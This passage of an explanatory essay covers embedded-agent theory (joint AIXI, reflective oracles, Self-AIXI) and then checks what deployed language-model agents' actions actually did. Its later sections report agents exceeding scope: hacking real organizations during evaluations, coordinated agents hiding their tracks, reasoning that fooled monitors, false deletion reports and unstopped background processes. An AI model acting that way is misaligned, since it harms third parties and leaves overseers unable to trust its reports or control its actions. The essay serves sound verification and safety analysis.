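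They also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but scores each one only on how well it predicts percepts. Its predictions dominate both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, so it can learn the copying environment. One of its hypotheses is joint AIXI's evidential predictor, which gains weight for predicting percepts well but not for predicting actions.

### Normalising the distribution

Joint AIXI can also learn to predict the copies if we normalise its distribution, which means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. In the constructed example, the correct eleventh percept had probability 0.33 and the wrong one had probability 0, so normalising raises the probability of the correct one to 0.33/0.33 = 1.

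This works in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers. As long as percepts keep arriving, the normalised probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. In the copying environment, the probability of a *wrong* percept therefore tends to zero whatever the actions are. By the negative result, the correct percept still gets too little probability on the bad sequences, so joint AIXI keeps overestimating the chance that no further percept will come. Martin and colleagues interpret this as overestimating the chance that it is about to die.

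I think normalising has a serious drawback for an embedded agent, because it makes the agent always certain that it will receive another percept. Suppose "free space" deletes the agent's program with probability 0.3 and otherwise earns 1, while "wait" always earns 0.8. If death earns nothing, freeing space is worth 0.7, so the agent should wait. But normalising redistributes the probability of death among the futures in which the agent survives, so the agent values freeing space at 1 and chooses it.

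### What the theorems leave open

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. A deployed agent's own policy would pick them, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's policy would ever produce a bad sequence. Bad sequences are uncomputable, but that doesn't rule out the policy producing one, because joint AIXI's hypotheses can't represent its policy either.

The result is less worrying for an ordinary program. If the server and its program both follow deterministic rules, the entire history is computable, and an outside observer using a universal distribution would learn to predict it. But the program can't be that observer, because no program can compute a universal distribution exactly.

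The positive result doesn't cover stochastic environments, such as one where a script times out at random in 20% of hours. Wyeth and Hutter think the theorem is unlikely to extend to such environments, though the question is open. To match what AIXI can do, they would like to prove that joint AIXI learns quickly under its own policy in every environment in AIXI's class.

### Including the agent among its own hypotheses

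Another approach is to make sure that the agent can consider the world it actually lives in. A learner has a "grain of truth" if its mixture gives positive weight to the true process behind its history. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if that process involves chance. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth because its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour.

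Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two learners, A and B, share a server, and A's policy is missing from B's hypotheses. If we add it, B's predictions change, and so does B's best policy. The new policy may be missing from A's hypotheses, and adding it there changes A's policy in turn. We need a set of hypotheses that already includes the policies of the agents that use it.

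**Reflective oracles** make such a set possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, and that machine may itself consult the oracle. A machine could therefore ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

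Reflective AIXI considers all environments that a machine with such an oracle can produce, including ones that contain other reflective AIXI agents. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Their main criticism is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

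Meulemans and colleagues object that when a machine never finishes computing, a reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the missing probability to 0 or 1, though they say this doesn't prevent accurate prediction in computable environments. They also classify reflective AIXI as "decoupled" because its own policy is separate from its environment, even though that environment can contain agents like it.

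**Self-AIXI**, which Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps one mixture over policies, which it updates on its actions, and another over environments, which it updates on percepts. At each step it picks the best action, assuming its predicted policy will choose the later ones. As the policy mixture learns to predict these improved choices, the agent effectively plans further ahead.

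Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the set of policies it considers contains its own. Both later papers note that Catt and co-authors didn't supply such a set, and that reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption limits how much worse the agent's predicted policy may do after an arbitrary action than after one of its usual actions. Meulemans and colleagues report that universal mixtures of the kind they study don't satisfy this second assumption.

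Self-AIXI can't represent the failing disk properly because its two mixtures are independent. It can learn from emitting "free space" that its settings are probably corrupt, but not that the disk is probably failing.

### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with a grain of truth. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates its weights on these universes after every action and every percept.

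Besides extending reflective oracles to universes, Meulemans and colleagues construct a new oracle, which indicates whether the agent's predictor gives a particular next bit a probability greater than *p*. The predictor is a mixture over machines that can query the same oracle. They prove that a consistent oracle exists, though it may not be unique. This oracle avoids assigning the probability of unfinished computations arbitrarily, but all agents that use it must start with the same weights. Each agent can also query it only a limited number of times per action, which makes infinite-horizon planning impossible, so the agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

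Joint prediction is especially useful when an environment contains copies of the agent. Suppose two copies of the server program each delete 4 GB of logs when they emit "free space", and after an update the second copy emits it in 95% of the hours when the first does. A predictor that has learned this pattern predicts that an average of 4 + 0.95 × 4 = 7.8 GB will be deleted when the first copy emits the phrase. The predictor doesn't need a separate definition of similarity between the copies, which functional decision theory needs but still lacks. However, 7.8 GB is an evidential estimate, and intervening on one copy's phrase still causes only 4 GB to be deleted.

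An agent that predicts its own actions doesn't necessarily use those predictions when it plans. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues call Bayes-optimal ignores its self-model and assumes it will choose optimally at every later step. Joint AIXI plans the same way.

On the server, this could be a serious mistake. Suppose "free space" earns 3 now but deletes the program's settings, while "wait" earns 1 and keeps them. In each of the next ten hours, the right phrase earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. From earlier incidents, the program's model has learned that the program emits the right phrase when it has its settings and the wrong one when it doesn't.

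| How the program plans | "Free space" | "Wait" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal later choices | 3 + 10 = 13 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Free space |
| Uses its self-model for later choices | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Wait |

The second row corresponds to a planner that looks one step ahead. Planning further ahead doesn't help here. A program that optimized over all eleven hours would correspond to the first row, because it would treat every later phrase as a free choice.

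A Bayes-optimal embedded agent also behaves exactly like a dualistic agent that is certain its environment is the one the joint predictor describes, so someone who watches only the phrases and percepts can't tell the two agents apart. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence but consider it misleading, because the embedded agent is still uncertain about which universe it is in.

### An agent that its environment computes

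All of these agents still exchange a fixed sequence of actions and percepts. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this assumption in two steps. It first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment decides which policy it gets. The model then treats an administrator who edits the settings like any other part of the environment, and the agent can in principle predict the edit, which AIXI can't.

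In this first version, an unlimited machine outside the environment still runs the agent's code. In the second version the environment runs it too, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides. The definition of value becomes remarkably short:

*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, ρ is the best available model of the world, *u* is a utility function, and γₜ determines how much each moment counts. The sum runs over the possible contents πₜ. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a maximum length.

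Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a pattern in it, its "heart", survives. If gliders from outside can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one that protects it longest, perhaps by detecting and avoiding gliders. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear soon after the start.

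The formula contains no actions, so it doesn't specify what any action refers to. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that set the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. They concede that their framework makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions, and that we know too little about ρ. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

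For the server, the framework would compare initial programs by how well the disk does over the following years. This could be a good way to choose a program, but it requires a model of the server in advance. If the program needs to learn, the search has to find a program that learns.

| Approach | Beliefs about its own actions | Can an action be evidence about the environment? | What runs the agent |
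|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | No | An unlimited computer outside the environment |
| Joint AIXI | Part of one joint distribution | Yes | An unlimited computer outside its hypotheses |
| Reflective AIXI | None | No | A machine with an oracle, of a kind its environment may also contain |
| Self-AIXI | A separate distribution | No | An unlimited computer, or a machine with an oracle |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Part of one joint distribution | Yes | The universe, with an oracle |
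| Space-time embedding | Whatever its program computes | Depends on the program | The environment, with limited resources |

### Actions the agent never tries

Even a grain of truth guarantees accurate predictions only for the history that occurs. A false belief that an action would be catastrophic can last forever because the agent never takes the action, just as the server program never found out what deliberately waiting does. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes each agent's policy look optimal to that agent and is never contradicted.

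AIXI has the same problem, even though it is not part of its world. The starting weight it gives each environment depends on the programming language used to measure the length of that environment's description. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of this language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

An agent with broad enough beliefs will try some actions just for the information, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this is often too little to overcome a belief that an action would be catastrophic. In Thompson sampling, a more active method, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Adapting this method to embedded agents is still future work. It would also be dangerous for the server program to use it to learn about a deletion that removes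 the program. An engineer can instead try that deletion on a spare copy of the server and add the outcome to the program's records.

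## Checking what actions refer to in deployed language-model agents

An engineer who tries out a deletion on a spare server can compare the phrase the program emitted with what happened to the disk. With an agent built on a language model, she has more steps to compare. The model produces only text, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, turns some of that text into commands. One round goes like this:

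1. The runtime writes a prompt that contains the task, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far.
2. The model emits text. Part of it may be a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format.
3. The runtime parses the text, checks the call against its permissions and passes it to the tool.
4. The tool acts, for example by deleting files or sending an email.
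5. The runtime adds the tool's output to the prompt as more text, and the next round begins unless a stopping rule applies.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the line between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", again after Descartes. In a brain, the parts that predict, remember and control movement are closely connected, whereas in these agents the runtime stores the memory, enforces permissions, and decides when to retry a failed call and when to stop. The model has access to any of this only if the runtime writes it into the prompt. The cut remains as long as the runtime performs these functions, whether the model is trained on human text, on the results of its own tool calls, or on both.

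The runtime can change what a tool call does. Suppose a language model now manages the server and makes one call to delete the oldest 4 GB of logs. The tool deletes them but responds too late, so the runtime repeats the call and the tool deletes the other 4 GB. The model chose only the first deletion. If the prompt shows only one call and one success message, a report of "4 GB deleted" is consistent with the prompt but wrong, because 8 GB were deleted.

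As with the server program's script, the actions are texts if the boundary encloses only the model, and commands if it also encloses the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that the cut between model and runtime will become harder to see, because companies may increasingly sell the two as one product. Training on tool use also moves rules about stopping and recovery from the runtime into the model, so outsiders have fewer places to read or change them. For now, every tool call crosses the cut as text that an engineer can log, which helps anyone checking an agent.

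### Sensitivity to the interface

The text format also has a drawback. The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime words the prompt, describes the tools, stores memory and handles retries. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this "wrapper sensitivity". The paper gives no numbers of its own and relies on two earlier studies, one on prompt formatting and one on how models use long inputs.

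When Mu and colleagues reassigned a small model's action codes, its success rate fell, though the size of the drop may differ in larger models. A test result evidently applies to the combination of a model and its interface, so an engineer who renames a tool should repeat her tests even if the tool's code hasn't changed.

A bad interface can also hide a model's abilities. A small repair to the runtime may then let the model use abilities that nobody tested, which *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes as a safety risk.

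### Deletions that left the data in place

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 interacting with a group of agents, often trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source runtime that connects a language model to stored memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and the chat platform Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

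The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so they lacked boundary integrity by design. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly.

In the first case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent that wasn't hers, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the email account. She approved this twice, and Ash ran the reset and reported that it was complete.

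The reset had deleted the mail setup on Ash's own machine. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash could no longer use its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

The action did not have its intended meaning, because "email account" could refer to the setup on Ash's machine or to the mailbox at the provider. The goal concerned the mailbox, but the command changed the setup. If the agent's boundary includes the mail software, boundary integrity also failed, because the agent's own command removed one of its channels. A specification that listed "send an email" among Ash's actions would have stopped being correct after the reset.

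Shapira and colleagues compare the case to the frame problem, because the agent didn't account for what else the reset would change. The comparison fits the loss of the mail software well but the survival of the email less well, because even a complete list of side effects wouldn't have made a command on Ash's machine delete the email at the provider.

The false report that the information had been deleted then spread to two public records. The next day, Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". Another agent later put Ash on a list of offenders for accessing and deleting confidential information.

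Other cases failed in different places:

- A researcher asked Ash to write the time into a file and monitor whether the file went stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping rule and announced that the setup was complete. This was true, but a short request had become a permanent change to the owner's server. The meaning failed, because nothing in the request or the commands fixed when "monitor" ends.
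- An agent called Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but disclosed it when he asked for the whole email. Sending the email was also disclosing the number, one action under two descriptions in Anscombe's sense, and the refusal covered only one of them. A rule that mentions the effect, "the number leaves the mailbox", would cover both.
- Someone asked Jarvis for all emails from a 12-hour period and got a list of six. When he asked it to check again, it listed 18. The meaning of "all" had failed the first time, and the first list gave no sign that anything was missing.
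- An agent called Flux received its own Discord messages back, tagged with its user ID, and treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed twin. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Here the boundary failed, because the agent's actions returned as percepts that seemed to come from someone else.

### Real companies in simulated exercises

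The agents in that study mostly affected their owners' machines and accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes actions that reached organizations unconnected to the test. Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model has to retrieve hidden text, called a flag, from a machine in a fictional scenario. An outside firm had built the tests involved in these incidents.

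The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment with more detail about what each model had aimed at:

| Model | Intended target | What it reached | How its reasoning described the target |
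|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A fictional company | A real company with a matching name | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A fictional company | The public registry for Python software, 15 outside systems that installed a harmful package from it, and a security firm's database | A simulated internet with scripted participants |
| Internal research model, one run | A test machine, which shut down automatically after 24 hours | Unrelated outside systems | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet, and in the end a real company |

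The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this incident and doesn't consider it more severe than the other three.

Boundary integrity failed in every case. The agent and its test network were described as isolated from the rest of the world, but an unlisted channel connected them to it. An engineer would have found this channel by inspecting the server, but not by reading the prompt, which can't show that its own statements are wrong.

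The prompts also lacked semantic precision, because they asked for the flag without specifying which systems the models could search for it. In the Opus 4.7 case, the same name referred to both the company invented for the test and a real company on the internet. A list of permitted machines would have made clear which one "the target" meant, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

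Two other incidents from 2026 suggest limits to what a correct specification can achieve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so nobody had misdescribed the connection.

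In the other incident, the test environment was isolated, but OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, investigations by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents acted together and often tried to cover their tracks.

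### What the models took their targets to be

In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems mainly because they mistook them for parts of the simulation, and that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

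One experiment tested whether the models could have recognised real systems from the evidence they had. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of actions, attributed it to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, where fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the run.

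Another experiment tested whether the label "simulated" affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic re-ran the model from a point just before it committed to uploading the package, and edited the preceding output so that the internet looked more clearly real. The share of reruns in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45%.

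Only a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

These results affect how to interpret an agent's logs. In the July account, the word "simulated" in the model's reasoning seemed to show what the model took its actions to refer to. But if the model acts much the same whether its reasoning contains "simulated" or "possibly real", the word explains little about the action. Anthropic found the same problem in automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed, but they caught the other two incidents that Anthropic had analysed in depth.

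The reruns also measured how sensitive a large model is to its interface. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the next harmful action:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
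| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The sentence means the same thing and forbids the same actions in every row. Stating the scope once, at the top of a prompt, therefore doesn't ensure that the statement still governs what the model does hours later. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

The other two models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. When the research model's instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it abandoned its task in every rerun, within four turns of finding its target gone. The original instructions included no such command, so the model had to take some other action.

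All these percentages warrant caution because language models did most of the grading. The reruns also started in the middle of a transcript, so a model may partly have been continuing harmful behaviour that was already in front of it. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 carried an internal signal that it was real. These translations can contain fabricated content, though, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

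The July report credited the research model with stopping once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The report correctly described what happened, but the model may have stopped partly by luck.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became safer. Dividing the six runs by the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed gives about one in 23,500. But that review missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to computer security. It found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The rate over this larger set is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times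 lower than the first.

Neither total is enough to calculate a failure rate for these agents. That would require the number of runs in which a model had live internet access, no list of permitted systems, and a task that pushed it to look beyond the test network. The seven runs also aren't independent, because four of them repeated the same evaluation and hit the same company. Outsiders learn only about incidents that someone detects and publishes, and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves.

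Shapira and colleagues say that they didn't set out to estimate failure rates. Their participants tried to make the agents fail, and the published cases are a selection. A single case can still refute a general claim. Ash's email, for example, refutes the claim that the data is gone whenever an agent reports a deletion. Unlike a failure rate, a well-documented case can also show at which step the reference went wrong.

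Repeated trials can measure how often an agent takes a harmful action, but only under the conditions tested. Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may reveal little about what they would do on the real internet.

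Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from the company whose models caused them. METR has agreed to investigate them independently. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's November report on Anthropic's AI research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

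### A contract for a tool call

An engineer can check a single tool call without a failure rate by comparing readings of the machine before and after the call with a statement of what the call is supposed to do. Programmers call such a statement a contract. It consists of a precondition, which must hold before the call, and an effect, which must hold afterwards. For an agent, the contract should also list what must stay the same, because a call could achieve the effect and still make unwanted changes.

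Suppose the server's agent has a tool called *delete_files*, which takes the name of a folder. The operator asks the agent to free some space, and the contract for this request is:

- Precondition: the folder is "logs", and no other job is adding or deleting files.
- Effect: the log folder is empty, and at least 10 GB are free.
- Unchanged: the agent's own 2 GB of settings and records, the 10 GB of backups and the 75 GB of customers' data.

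This acts as a selection function, because it picks one reading of "free some space". It also catches errors that a format check would miss. If the model emitted the call with the folder "backups", the runtime could parse it, since "backups" is a valid folder name. The deletion would leave 15 GB free, which is more than enough. But the call violates the precondition, so the runtime can block it before it runs.

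### Checking one deletion

Now suppose the model emits the right call, with the folder "logs". The runtime passes it to the tool, which runs a command that deletes every file in that folder. The tool returns "8 GB of files deleted". The agent then reports to the operator, "I freed 8 GB, and 13 GB are now available."

The text named the right folder, the command matched the text, and the report follows from the tool's message and the earlier reading of 5 GB. So far, someone who compared only these texts with each other would find nothing wrong.

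But a stalled search program still had 5 GB of the logs open for reading. On Linux, deleting an open file removes its name from the folder, while the contents stay on the disk until the last program using the file closes it. The engineer's readings of the disk, in gigabytes, are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's settings and records | 2 | 2 |
| Logs listed in the folder | 8 | 0 |
| Deleted logs still held open | 0 | 5 |
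| Backups | 10 | 10 |
| Customers' data | 75 | 75 |
| Free space | 5 | 8 |

The precondition held because the search program was only reading. Everything that should have stayed the same did, and the log folder is empty. But the effect failed because only 8 GB are free instead of the required 10. Both numbers in the report are wrong, since the call freed 3 GB and left 8 GB available.

The agent's boundary stayed intact in this case. The runtime carried one call out and one message back, and nothing else touched the agent's files. The failure was in the meaning of "delete", which referred to names in a folder in the tool and to disk space in the agent's report. Similarly, Ash's email survived because the command acted on something other than the data.

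To catch this, the engineer has to take the second reading from the disk. She also needs the whole table, not just the last row. If a backup job had broken the precondition by deleting 5 GB of old backups during the call, the disk would have had 13 GB free and the agent's report would have looked correct.

The time of the reading matters too. When someone closes the stalled program an hour later, the missing 5 GB becomes free, and "13 GB are now available" becomes true. The engineer should record the time of each reading, and the runtime should take the second reading before it lets the agent report that the job is done.
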